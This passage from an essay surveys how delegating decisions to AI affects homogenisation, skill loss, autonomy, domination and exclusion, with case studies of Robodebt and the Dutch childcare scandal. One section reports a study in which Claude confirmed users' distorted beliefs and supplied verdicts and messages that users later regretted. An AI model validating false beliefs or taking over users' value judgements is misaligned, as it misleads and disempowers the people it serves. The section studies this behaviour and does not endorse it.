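Lock-in would require people and models to keep reinforcing each other, so similar answers alone do not establish it. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno regard the full loop as unstudied. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), by Tianyi Qiu and colleagues, comes closest to studying it, using simulations and records of real conversations with GPT models. It found that the diversity of the conversations dropped suddenly after new versions were released and stayed lower. The drop fits a feedback loop, but a new version may also attract different users or questions, so it is not strong evidence that people's beliefs have converged.

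The evidence is even thinner for relationships. The worry is that people who quarrel with a brother or sister now ask an assistant what to do instead of asking various friends. Friends often give bad advice, but it varies from friend to friend. If an assistant is too quick to recommend breaking off contact in one kind of quarrel, nearly everyone who has that quarrel will hear the same advice, and fewer people will reconcile and show others that it can work. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2021) called the general problem "algorithmic monoculture" and showed that when many decision-makers use the same algorithm, the overall result can be worse even if the algorithm makes each of them more accurate individually.

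Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno do not think homogenisation is inevitable. Personalised systems, models from different cultures, varied prompts and distrust of algorithms could weaken it. An assistant may even give more options to someone whose whole family gives the same advice. They also acknowledge that most existing studies measure people's intentions or their own reports of using AI, so nobody yet knows how common delegation in their strict sense is.

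### Assistants that write to friends and partners

People can also delegate part of a relationship. Danaher's *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants* discusses apps that send affectionate messages. Romantimatic reminded users to text their partners and offered some ready-made messages, while BroApp texted a man's girlfriend so that he could spend more time with his friends. The philosopher Evan Selinger objected that such apps are deceptive. He also argued that a loving message is valuable partly because the sender is thinking of the other person at that moment, which the app makes unnecessary.

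Danaher does not find the charge of deception very convincing. Someone could sincerely dictate three affectionate messages on Monday and have a phone send them at random times during the week. This defence works for "I love you" but less well for "I'm thinking about you", since a partner who reads that on Wednesday afternoon will assume the sender is thinking about them at that moment.

Danaher takes the point about attention more seriously, but thinks it applies only where the value of an act lies in doing it consciously at the time. A text saying that someone has arrived safely is valuable for its information, so a phone may as well send it. Where a message has both kinds of value, he suggests that people write it themselves at least some of the time. That requires them to keep the ability to write such messages, which heavy use of assistants might weaken.

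Danaher also points out that people automate affection without any technology. Many say "I love you too" out of habit, without thinking. If an app's message is worthless because nobody was paying attention, so is the habitual reply, yet few people worry about habits. He calls this the paradox of internal automaticity. He considers several answers, including that people have more control over their habits than over an app, but doubts that any fully resolves it.

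A habitual reply, unlike a scheduled message, usually happens while the other person is there, a difference Danaher does not discuss. A partner who looks hurt can interrupt the habit, but a scheduled message goes out regardless. An assistant could freeze a relationship this way. If the sender's feelings cool on Wednesday, Thursday's message still arrives, and the couple can put off a conversation they need to have. Today's language models can also write a fresh reply to each message, so the appearance of warmth could last much longer than it would with a few stock phrases. But an app that merely reminds someone to phone a neglected brother may revive a relationship that had already stalled. Danaher's principle allows for both cases because it depends on what the particular message is for.

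### Human offices are rigid too

Relationships were often rigid before anyone delegated them to software. *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems* (Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues, 2020) draws on the French sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied large organisations in the mid-twentieth century. Strict national control kept one of them, a clerical agency in Paris, from improving its poor working conditions and low morale. When the workload peaked, the agency enforced its rules more strictly, and morale fell further.

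Crozier also studied a state-owned industrial monopoly whose rules covered almost everything except machine breakdowns. Only maintenance workers could repair the machines, so they largely decided how and when repairs happened, which gave them power the rules had never granted. Pääkkönen and colleagues expect human discretion to accumulate in a similar way wherever it is uncertain how an algorithm will work. They examine risk scores in criminal courts, the allocation of housing to homeless people, and the matching of online workers to tasks. Even where decisions were rigidly automated, people found ways to influence the consequences.

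This suggests that algorithms may often move discretion instead of removing it. After the library switches to ebooks, a technician can probably still reset a loan. But the student, who could once talk to the librarian, is still worse off if she does not know the technician exists.

People can also change code faster than they can change a custom. The library could extend every loan in the exam period by editing one number, without persuading twenty librarians. Gritsenko and Wood note that after criticism of its effects on users' mental well-being, Facebook changed its algorithm to favour posts from friends and family. But the student cannot edit the number herself, and Facebook's users could only complain and wait. Quick changes can also disturb relationships that were doing well. For instance, two friends may stop seeing each other's posts after a company adjusts its feed.

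Pääkkönen and colleagues accept that engineers can retrain an algorithm after a mistake, but say that it cannot reflect on what is new about a case when deciding it. This is less true now. A library assistant built on a language model could read the student's explanation and recognise illness as a good reason, even if no designer had mentioned it. The library would still have to authorise the assistant to extend a loan.

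### Telling freezing from ordinary stability

Two friends who react to each other's posts 20 times every month may be stuck in a loop or may just like each other. The forecast is accurate either way, so its accuracy can't show which explanation is right. To find out, the network would have to intervene, for example by choosing some pairs at random and showing them only the basic selection for a few months, whatever the forecast. If their reactions fell from 20 to 10 a month, the forecast had been causing half of them.

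It could also randomly choose half of the pairs whose posts it had been hiding from each other and start showing them again. Pairs who went back to 20 and stayed there had been frozen, while those who soon fell back to 2 had probably lost interest anyway.

Exceptions are the useful evidence for whether putting a rule into code has made it more rigid. The library could count how many students asked for extra time, and how many got it, before and after the switch to ebooks. If as many students ask as before but hardly any get it, the rule has become more rigid. A fall in requests is harder to interpret, because students may be content with the new system or may have found nobody to ask. The library would need to survey them to find out which.

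Researchers who study homogenisation have to allow for people agreeing for good reasons, as nearly all doctors do when they advise against smoking. A convincing study would randomly assign people to one model, several models or none, follow them for a long time, and then change their circumstances so that the usual advice no longer fit. If the people who shared a model were slower to change course, that would be evidence of freezing. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno complain that research on people and AI has mostly looked at individual responses instead of whole populations over time. Such research is difficult partly because the companies that run the models and the social networks hold most of the data, and outsiders can seldom experiment on their systems without permission.

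## Does delegation make people less autonomous?

D'Agostino and Durante also warn that delegation may curtail people's freedom and autonomy. "Autonomy" can mean several things. Suppose a woman lets an AI assistant manage her money. After two years she may no longer be able to draw up a budget, which is a loss of skill. The assistant may steer her towards a savings account that earns the assistant's maker a commission, so her choice of account is not fully her own. And the maker may be free to change the assistant's rules or close her user account without giving a reason, which leaves her in the maker's power even if it never does either.

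Being steered by an assistant, losing a skill, and being unable to replace the assistant are harms that can occur separately. An assistant can steer an accountant who budgets well, for example, while someone who has forgotten how to budget may have an honest assistant that she could easily replace.

### The degeneration argument

In 1911, the mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead argued that civilisation advances as people become able to do more things without thinking about them. He compared thought to cavalry charges, which an army can make only a few times and should save for decisive moments. Danaher turns this into an argument for AI assistants. Mental effort is limited, so effort spent on trivial matters is unavailable for important ones. Assistants reduce the effort that trivial matters take, so people should hand more of them over to assistants.

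In *The Glass Cage* (2014), the writer Nicholas Carr objects that people may never spend the saved effort on important matters, because those who stop exercising their minds on small problems lose the ability to tackle large ones. He relies on the "generation effect", a finding from 1970s psychology that people remember material better if they have to work harder while learning it. Carr infers that tools that remove this work also weaken memory and understanding.

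Christof van Nimwegen and colleagues tested this idea in 2006 with a version of a puzzle about ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river. Some people used software that showed which moves the rules allowed, and others got no help. The people with help were faster at first, but those without it later solved the puzzle more efficiently and made fewer wrong moves. Eight months later, the unaided group also remembered better how to solve it.

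Danaher accepts that people probably get worse at tasks they stop doing, but he doesn't think this alone is an objection. He finds tracking his spending extremely boring and used to fail at it. His bank now sorts his purchases into categories and suggests a budget, and he saves more each month although he no longer keeps a mental tally. To make a general case against assistants, Carr would have to show that the decline spreads beyond the delegated task, or that it affects an ability so valuable that losing it would make life much worse.

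Carr does argue that it spreads, because the internet has already left people too distracted for serious thought. Danaher takes this more seriously, citing research by Clifford Nass that found people who constantly work among distractions are less able to focus when they need to. But that research is about distraction, not delegation, and an assistant that answers routine messages might reduce its user's distractions.

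Danaher also points to a benefit that Carr leaves out. Research by Sendhil Mullainathan and Eldar Shafir suggests that people who are short of money or time reason less well and have less self-control, because the shortage occupies their minds. An assistant that took over some of their planning could free the attention they need to deal with the shortage.

Danaher concludes that people should probably avoid an assistant if the task is valuable in itself, the decline is likely to be widespread and the practical benefit is slight. This rule is permissive because all three conditions must hold. It also gives little weight to the risk of losing access to the tool, which he considers rare enough that practising without it may waste effort. That is reasonable for household budgets, and he limits his argument to personal uses. It is less convincing for a doctor, whose patients suffer if the tool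 is unavailable and the doctor has lost the skill.

### Skill loss among endoscopists and programmers

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology) examines whether this kind of loss occurred among 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland. The centres had started using AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies, but only for some patients. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after.

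The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never got the AI, so something else that changed at the same time may have contributed. For example, the doctors did 1,382 examinations in the later period, including those with AI, up from 795 in the earlier one, and tired doctors may miss more. The study also cannot show whether the doctors' detection rate would have recovered if the AI had been taken away. The result is worrying and needs to be repeated with a control group.

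In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), an Anthropic study, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers, most of them junior, to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them. A randomly chosen group could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, on which the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assisted group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

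Because Shen and Tamkin assigned the assistant at random, it is probably what lowered the scores. On the other hand, the quiz came straight after the tasks and covered a single library, so the result says little about what a programmer will know after five years of working with AI. The scores also varied with how people used the assistant. Those who had it write most of their code did badly, while some who asked it to explain things did about as well as the people without it. (They chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers may simply have learned more.)

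This pattern fits a distinction that Danaher takes from the complexity scientist David Krakauer. Skilled abacus users can calculate without an abacus because they have learned to picture one, whereas people who depend on a calculator are no better at arithmetic without it. Krakauer thinks AI assistants are more like calculators. The programmers' results suggest that the same assistant can work like an abacus or a calculator, depending on what people ask it for.

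Skill may matter even when the tool never fails. Dowding and Taylor cite a 2019 study in which neural networks classified images of suspected skin cancers better than dermatologists did, but combining the two was more accurate still. Doctors can improve on the AI's results only if they can still judge images themselves. If using the AI weakens that ability, the combination may be no better than the AI alone.

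### The freedom to choose without manipulation

People can keep all their skills and still choose badly because somebody has arranged the choice. Danaher tests AI assistants against three conditions for autonomous choice that he takes from the philosopher Joseph Raz. The person must understand the reasons for the choice, have enough worthwhile options, and be free from coercion and manipulation.

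A user can meet the condition about reasons even if her assistant is opaque. She often cannot tell why it recommends one hotel over another, but she may have a good reason for following it, such as having liked the last six hotels it found. Danaher sees a serious problem only if she defers so automatically that she no longer decides to do so. An assistant may well help with options, because nobody can consider every film on a streaming service, and a shortlist of ten gives most people more of a real choice than a catalogue of ten thousand.

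Manipulation worries him most. A canteen that puts fruit at eye level is nudging its customers, who can still choose cake. The legal scholar Karen Yeung calls the digital version "hypernudging", because software can keep rearranging the options for each person as it learns what works on them. The company that runs the software may have quite different interests from its customers, and a handful of companies supply most of the assistants.

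Danaher thinks critics exaggerate how new this threat to autonomy is. Nobody forms preferences free from outside influence, and for centuries the Church controlled ordinary Europeans' choices more tightly than technology companies do now. Personalised software often serves preferences its user already had. It is also easier to find out whom to blame when a few well-known companies hold the power, as when Cambridge Analytica was found to have used Facebook data to target voters. He accepts that regulators must deal with some of the risk, but urges people not to feel helpless. They can refuse an assistant, especially if they have few options to sort through and distrust its maker, and they know better than anyone whether their past choices have made them happy.

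The comparison with the Church sets a low standard, since few people now regard its former hold over daily life as a model of autonomy. The argument from self-knowledge is better, but it depends on people noticing when an assistant has misled them, and evidence from real conversations suggests that they often don't.

### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude in one week of December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic. The paper calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. Suppose a woman wants to save a forest but is too busy to write to the planning authority, so she asks an AI to do it for her. If the letter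 doesn't express her view, she has been disempowered, even though she understands the situation and knows what she cares about.

This definition doesn't count most loss of skill as disempowerment. Someone who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars is not disempowered in this sense, because she still gets where she wants to go. Deferring to someone isn't disempowering in itself either, since patients can sensibly defer to doctors.

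Researchers can seldom tell from a transcript what a person's real values are. Sharma and colleagues therefore mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, by having one of Anthropic's models rate each relevant conversation from "none" to "severe". They looked for three patterns:

- Claude might distort a user's view of reality, for instance by confirming that the neighbours were spying on her. Severe cases made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300.
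- Users might hand over moral judgements, such as whether a partner was a bad person.
- Users might hand over actions that express their values, such as what to write to a former partner. Severe cases of this pattern and of handing over moral judgements were rarer, but each still occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations.

The rates depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of these patterns, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use. Because so many conversations are about code, an average over all of them understates the problem in subjects such as relationships and lifestyle.

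Signs that someone had actually been disempowered were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and most of them continued to believe it. In 0.018%, or about 270 of the 1.5 million, users had done something that did not fit their values. Typically, they had sent a message that Claude had drafted and then regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". These figures probably miss many cases, because people who regret a message may not tell the chatbot.

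Errors in the ratings could also push the figures up. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard for events this rare. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes alone would make up 0.05% of conversations, most of the 0.076%. Some of the advice that counted as potentially disempowering may also have been good. A woman whom Claude told to leave a violent man could be much better off, but a transcript would not show it.

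These results involve little manipulation, in the sense of a company steering people towards its own ends. Users mostly asked for verdicts and scripts, and Claude supplied them. In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This counts against Danaher's confidence in people's judgement, at least when they judge straight away. It also creates a problem for developers, who often train models partly on such ratings. Anthropic had trained its preference model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but the model sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher.

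In the feedback data, the share of conversations with such potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why. People may have come to trust Claude more, or different people may have started leaving feedback.

### Being in someone else's power

A company could fix all of this and still hold a great deal of power over its users. In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit asks whether a slave with a kindly master is free. The master never interferes, but the slave can do as he likes only while the master stays in a good mood, so he has reason to keep the master happy. Pettit concludes that freedom requires non-domination, which means that nobody has the power to interfere in a person's choices without having to answer to that person's interests.

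*Algorithms and Autonomy*, by Rubel, Castro and Pham, applies an account of freedom as "undominated self-government" to information technology. The phrase usefully combines two requirements, because a person may be undominated and still fail to govern herself, for example if she asks a chatbot what to do before every decision.

The developers of AI assistants have some of the master's power. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users who had grown attached to GPT-4o or built their work around it complained, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. If only interference counts, the removal did little harm. By Pettit's standard, the users were as dependent on OpenAI after they got the model back as before, because OpenAI had restored it as a favour. A right to several months' notice, or a way to take their data and settings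 to another company, would have made them less dependent.

Danaher replies that nobody has to use an assistant, and he is right to the extent that users who can leave easily are not seriously dominated. Workers usually have less choice. In *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries*, Alex Rosenblat and Luke Stark (2016) studied Uber drivers in the United States, using interviews and drivers' online forums. Uber told drivers they were independent entrepreneurs, but they had a few seconds to accept a trip without knowing its destination. The company could also change fares without consulting them and remove drivers whose passengers rated them too low. The study was small and shows how the system worked rather than how most drivers felt about it.

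Uber has since begun to show many American drivers the fare and destination before they accept a trip. That helps them choose, but the company could decide to stop providing the information. A driver with a loan on his car and no other platform in town would have to put up with the change.

A human dispatcher can keep the best trips for friends and punish a driver who answers back, which is the kind of arbitrary power Pettit has in mind. A program that gives each trip to the nearest car removes that power. However, somebody at the company chose the rule and can replace it overnight for every driver at once, so automation shifts power from dispatchers to head office.

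The main difficulty with non-domination is that too many kinds of power can violate it. Banks, landlords and governments can all upset people's plans, so the idea is useful only with an account of which checks make power acceptable. For a driver who has lost access to the app, plausible checks are a stated reason, an appeal to a person who can reverse the decision, and an outside body that can overrule the company. It is much easier to establish whether a worker has these checks than whether someone has manipulated her.

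### What 272 experts expect

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 specialists in AI risk about 24 dangers, including loss of human agency and autonomy. In late 2025 they ran three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts anonymously give ratings and reasons, see the others' responses and can then revise their own. Participants rated only the risks they knew about, and 127 claimed expertise in loss of agency.

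The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as they were. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or the global collapse of democracy. With pragmatic precautions, all 24 risks still had at least a 5% chance, but only five stayed above 10%. Loss of agency was not one of those five, so the experts put it between 5% and 10%.

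That figure is startlingly high for a loss of skills such as budgeting, and it is best read as a sign of concern. It is hard to know what the experts had in mind. They rated harm in ten areas, such as physical injury, financial loss and privacy, but none covers a decline in skill or self-direction. The definition of the risk also combined people handing over key decisions, losing control and becoming "cognitively enfeebled". Saeri and colleagues caution that their panellists were not trained forecasters, that specialists often give higher odds of disaster than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried.

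In the written comments, one expert feared that people would hand more and more decisions to tools owned by the same two companies, weakening critical thinking and giving the owners more influence. Another expected society to depend so heavily on millions of interacting AI agents that nobody could switch them off to find out what had gone wrong. The experts disagreed about who should act. One held users primarily responsible and wanted them to learn when to delegate, while another blamed developers, who decide how much autonomy a product leaves its users.

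The panel was more worried about concentrated power, a separate risk on the list. It estimated an 18% chance that this would lead to catastrophe without new precautions and an 11% chance with them, and agreed that AI users were extremely vulnerable to it.

### The case that delegation makes people freer

Dowding and Taylor argue that algorithms can enlarge people's freedom, drawing on the economist Amartya Sen. Sen judges social arrangements by people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be. Two pupils may have the same teacher and the same books, but if one has attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, she may learn less from them. Medication or assistive technology can give her a capability that equal resources did not. By the same reasoning, a man who cannot make sense of a tax form gains a capability from software that fills it in, even if he never learns to do it himself.

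Dowding and Taylor, like Danaher, think that a program can make choosing easier by narrowing a long list of options. They suggest that such programs could become part of an "extended mind", as a notebook does for someone with a poor memory.

Their most interesting argument concerns weakness of will. People often want one thing on reflection and another in the moment. Someone who would like to watch more classic films but always ends up watching a sitcom could set her streaming service to favour the classics. She would be delegating to keep to her own aims, much as people arrange for part of their salary to go straight into savings. It is hard to see how this makes her less autonomous, since she chooses how her future choices will be made.

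This argument is a fairly good reply to Carr. Almost everyone depends on skills they lack, and people who grew all their own food would have less time for other decisions. The argument also shows why counting delegated decisions is a poor way to measure lost autonomy, since the woman with the classic films has handed over more decisions than before and has more control over her evenings.

The argument works less well against the worry about power. A capability that depends on a company's software lasts only as long as the company allows, and the streaming service may drop the setting if sitcoms keep people watching longer. Dowding and Taylor recognise the danger that people could "be dominated by our enhanced decision-making machinery", and the competition and outside evaluation they recommend would reduce it. The argument also assumes that people already know what they want, which was true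 of the woman who wanted classic films but not of many of the people who asked Claude whether to leave their partners.

### Which kinds of delegation reduce autonomy?

Delegation usually makes people freer when they set the aim themselves, can recognise a bad result and could switch to something else. Budgeting software, film filters and help with tax forms mostly meet these conditions. People hardly miss the skills they lose this way, and they can use the time they save as they like.

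Delegating a task is riskier when the same person must sometimes do it alone or supervise it. Endoscopists, for example, need to find growths when the AI is off and notice when it highlights the wrong thing. Hospitals could maintain these skills by having endoscopists do some examinations unaided, but if the AI does improve detection, those patients would be more likely to have growths missed. Practising on recorded examinations would be safer. It is sensible for learners to ask for explanations before asking for finished work, at least until they can tell good work from bad.

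People give up more when they delegate the question of what they value. An assistant can list the reasons for and against moving in with someone and leave the decision to the user, but if it gives a verdict, or writes every message to a boyfriend, it can end up making the decision even though nobody intended that. The risk is greater for people in distress. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300, and disempowerment was more common in those conversations.

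The clearest losses of autonomy occur when one person delegates and another has to live with the result. Uber, for example, saves money by delegating the management of its drivers to software, but a driver cannot argue with the software's decisions. Sen's argument gives no reason to accept this unless the driver also becomes able to do more, such as working hours that suit him. Some drivers value that flexibility highly, and they would keep all of it if the company also had to explain its decisions and reverse the wrong ones.

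## Who is shut out of decisions and of work?

An Uber driver who cannot challenge the company's software has no say in a decision about his own work. D'Agostino and Durante warn that delegation may exclude whole parts of society in this way, from both decision-making and the labour market.

Handing decisions to an algorithm can shut out quite different people. Suppose a government uses a computer program to check welfare payments. A claimant may get no chance to explain her circumstances before the program cuts her payment. The official who used to listen to claimants may have nothing left to decide. Citizens, most of whom will never claim the benefit, may lose their say over the rules if nobody tells them or their representatives what the program does. A remedy for one group may do little for the others. For example, an appeal can get the claimant her money back without giving voters any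 control over the rules.

### Danaher's argument about algocracy

The sociologist A. Aneesh used "algocracy" for organisations in which algorithms structure what people can do, as prices do in a market and rules do in a bureaucracy. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), applies the word to government and argues as follows:

1. Legitimate procedures for making decisions must let people take part in them and understand them.
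2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems leaves less room for both.
3. Relying on such systems therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

A procedure is legitimate in this sense if it gives the state the right to impose the result on people. Danaher thinks legitimacy depends on both the results and the process that produces them. If only results mattered, a court could treat witnesses cruelly whenever doing so made its verdicts more accurate. If only the process mattered, a respectful process would be legitimate even if it clearly led to bad decisions.

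The first premise draws on the philosopher David Estlund's objection to rule by experts, or "epistocracy". Experts might make better decisions, but the public could not always examine their reasons. Danaher asks for a fair amount of understanding. Taxpayers must be able to scrutinise the factors that lead a program to pick someone out as a likely tax evader, not just know that the program does this. They need not follow every line of code.

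Danaher supports the second premise with the example of Amazon's warehouses, where software assigns each new item to any shelf with space. The workers know the system's purpose, but they can't find anything without the software. Public decisions could come to depend on software in the same way, as useful systems are adopted one at a time. Secrecy and complexity make this hard to prevent, especially as each new program depends on others that different teams wrote. Danaher responds to the objection that the programmers may then be the real rulers by arguing that these systems can outgrow even their programmers' understanding, and that rule by programmers would just be another epistocracy.

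The first premise is demanding, since hardly anyone understood how tax offices chose people to audit even before the offices used algorithms. Danaher accepts that the public already defers to experts, but sees this as a compromise that people should improve on if they can. The premise is most convincing when the state can take someone's money or freedom, and much less convincing for decisions like the timing of traffic lights.

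Danaher doesn't recommend dismantling algorithmic systems, because they can do a lot of good, for instance by finding tax evasion that an understaffed agency would miss. He considers four ways to keep people involved, and doubts that any of them would be enough alone:

- Human reviewers could check the algorithm's decisions, but they may be unable to follow an opaque one. If only experts can follow it, the public has swapped rule by algorithm for rule by experts.
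- Drugs or implants could improve people's thinking, but modest improvements would not let anyone follow a system that sorts billions of pieces of data.
- Citizens could record officials, a practice that its advocates call "sousveillance". The recordings would not explain how an algorithm reached its result.
- Everyone could have a personal AI that interprets other algorithms. Most people would depend on somebody else to build it, and they might end up deferring to it.

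He thinks combining review and enhancement is the most promising approach, but he isn't optimistic. The personal AI has become much more realistic since 2016, because a language model can now explain an official letter and draft a reply. It still can't examine a rule the government keeps secret, and the reply is useful only if someone is required to read it.

### Reasons that other people could accept

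People can understand a decision and still disagree about which standards it should meet, a problem Reuben Binns takes up in the special issue that D'Agostino and Durante edited. Suppose a bank has explained how its program scored a loan application, and the applicant still thinks the method is unfair. The explanation is only a formality if the bank's standards always win, but if the applicant's always win, anyone can veto even a careful and accurate system.

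Binns's answer is public reason, an idea he takes from John Rawls and other political philosophers. The bank must justify its system by facts and principles, such as equality of opportunity, that all reasonable people could accept. If the bank can say only that a neural network produced the score, its justification may fail by default. The requirement also limits complaints, so a tenant whom landlords used to prefer because of his religion has no public reason to object when a fairer program ends that preference.

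This rules out some bad justifications but often doesn't settle which of two decent ones is better. In the dispute over schooling and car insurance, for example, reasonable people accept both accuracy and equal treatment as principles, and Binns leaves open how much weight each should have.

The philosopher Seth Lazar argues that people exercise power through algorithms when they use them to affect others' prospects, limit their options or shape what they believe and want. In his account, a good purpose is not enough to justify this power. The right people must also hold it and use it by proper procedures. Lazar thinks they owe explanations to the whole community as well as to the individual, since citizens cannot authorise or restrain a power whose use they can't see. An individual explanation can settle one complaint and leave a bad rule in force for everyone else.

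### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, known as Robodebt, to recover welfare benefits it believed it had overpaid. The system used simple arithmetic, with no advanced AI. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the steps. The program took a person's annual pay from tax records, spread it evenly across the year's fortnights, and compared the average with what the person had reported earning in each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the government asked the person to prove that their reported earnings were correct, and it demanded money from anyone who did not.

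Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights of the year, then loses her job and earns nothing in the other 13. She claims benefit only while she is out of work, and truthfully reports no income. The program calculates her average fortnightly pay in Australian dollars as

$$\frac{13 \times 2{,}000 + 13 \times 0}{26} = 1{,}000$$

The program then treats her as if she had hidden A$1,000 of income in every fortnight she was on benefit. Suppose the full benefit is A$550 a fortnight and the government deducts 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100. (The real rates were different.) With no income, she should get the full A$550. With an income of A$1,000, she would lose half of A$900, or A$450. The program calculates an overpayment of A$450 for each of 13 fortnights, a total of A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

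The tax record and her report were both accurate. The mistake was to treat average pay over the year as actual pay in each fortnight, which can create a false debt whenever someone earns less than one 26th of their yearly pay in a fortnight on benefit. The method also couldn't identify cheats. A man who earned A$1,000 in all 26 fortnights and hid it while on benefit would have the same records as the woman, with yearly pay of A$26,000 and 13 reports of zero. Telling them apart would require payslips, bank statements or similar evidence.

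The law had also encouraged irregular earnings. Since 1980, Australia has amended its social security legislation more than 20 times to get people on benefits to take part-time and casual work, according to an article on the tax policy website Austaxpolicy.

In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), Justice Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of about A$4,100 each. It had recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly through private debt collectors. According to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*, the government twice pursued Katherine Prygodicz, who launched the case, for more than A$14,000. One mother told the court that her son had killed himself after the government demanded a debt that she says he did not owe.

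The government promised to withdraw the debts and refund the money. Under the 2021 settlement it also paid A$112 million, including legal costs. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) then uncovered new information, and the claimants' lawyers appealed against the settlement in 2024. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lists the terms the court approved on 23 June 2026: A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants and a total cost to the government of more than A$2.4 billion. The compensation works out at an average of about A$3,800 per registered claimant.

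Claimants had to register by May 2026, and those who chose an individual assessment will not be paid before mid-2028. The deadline may well have shut out some of the people least able to answer the government's first letters.

### Why objections did not stop Robodebt

The government made claimants prove that they owed nothing. It looked for overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 tax year, so a person might need payslips from a casual job that had ended years earlier. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that disadvantage, disability or distress prevented some people from answering at all. Staff were supposed to use markers on files to exclude some vulnerable people or give them more help, but the markers often lapsed.

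Some people did appeal, and the tribunal that reviewed benefit decisions rejected averaging in many cases, but the scheme continued. A ruling could cancel one person's debt without changing how the government calculated everyone else's. The Royal Commission later recommended that the tribunal's successor publish its important rulings and that the departments bring them to senior officials' attention.

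Officials lost their part in the decision too. Self-Employed Australia, a lobby group, quotes the Royal Commission's report on how the work had changed. Compliance officers had previously used averaging only in limited circumstances, often after the claimant agreed that the figure matched their real income. Under Robodebt, the program applied it automatically unless the claimant supplied other evidence that the government accepted. The government aimed to reduce its staff's involvement and preferably eliminate it, and officers were no longer there to point out that a claimant was a seasonal worker.

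Citizens and their representatives might still have stopped the scheme if they had known about it. In 2014, the Department of Social Services received internal legal advice that averaging might not comply with the law. Changing the law would have required a vote in Parliament, but the proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues who were helping to prepare the proposal, and that in 2017 another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. In April of that year, the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was lawful, and the government resumed it after a pause of a few months.

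Robodebt therefore fits poorly with Danaher's emphasis on opacity. The error is easy to understand because the calculation only involved dividing by 26. Critics were publicly questioning the method's accuracy and lawfulness by the end of 2016, but the scheme ran for almost three more years. The people who understood the problem lacked the power to stop it, which supports the participation part of Danaher's first premise. Robodebt also easily fails Binns's test of justification, since no reasonable person would accept a debt for wages they never earned, but the test helps only if someone can make the government apply it.

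The Royal Commission made recommendations that would help each of the excluded groups. It recommended giving claimants a clear path to review and a plain-language explanation of any automated process. It said the benefits agency should consult frontline staff when designing new programs. It also said the government should consult advocacy groups before changing the system, and open the rules and algorithms to independent experts.

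### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a more sophisticated system, a model that learned from past cases to choose which childcare benefit claims officials should check. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) reports that the model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk, and that officials who reviewed a claim got no explanation of its score. The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, though not all because of the model. Under its strict reading of the law, a parent who had left a small contribution unpaid could have to repay a whole year's benefit, often more than €10,000. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

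Neither the parents nor the officials could see why the Dutch model had picked someone, and that opacity mattered. But people were still involved in the decisions, and the ruinous debts came from an all-or-nothing rule that officials applied and courts long upheld. The model helped choose who would face that rule, whereas the Australian program claimed debts that people did not owe. Removing the Dutch model would have made the choice of families less discriminatory, but families chosen some other way would have faced the same rule.

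### Exclusion from work

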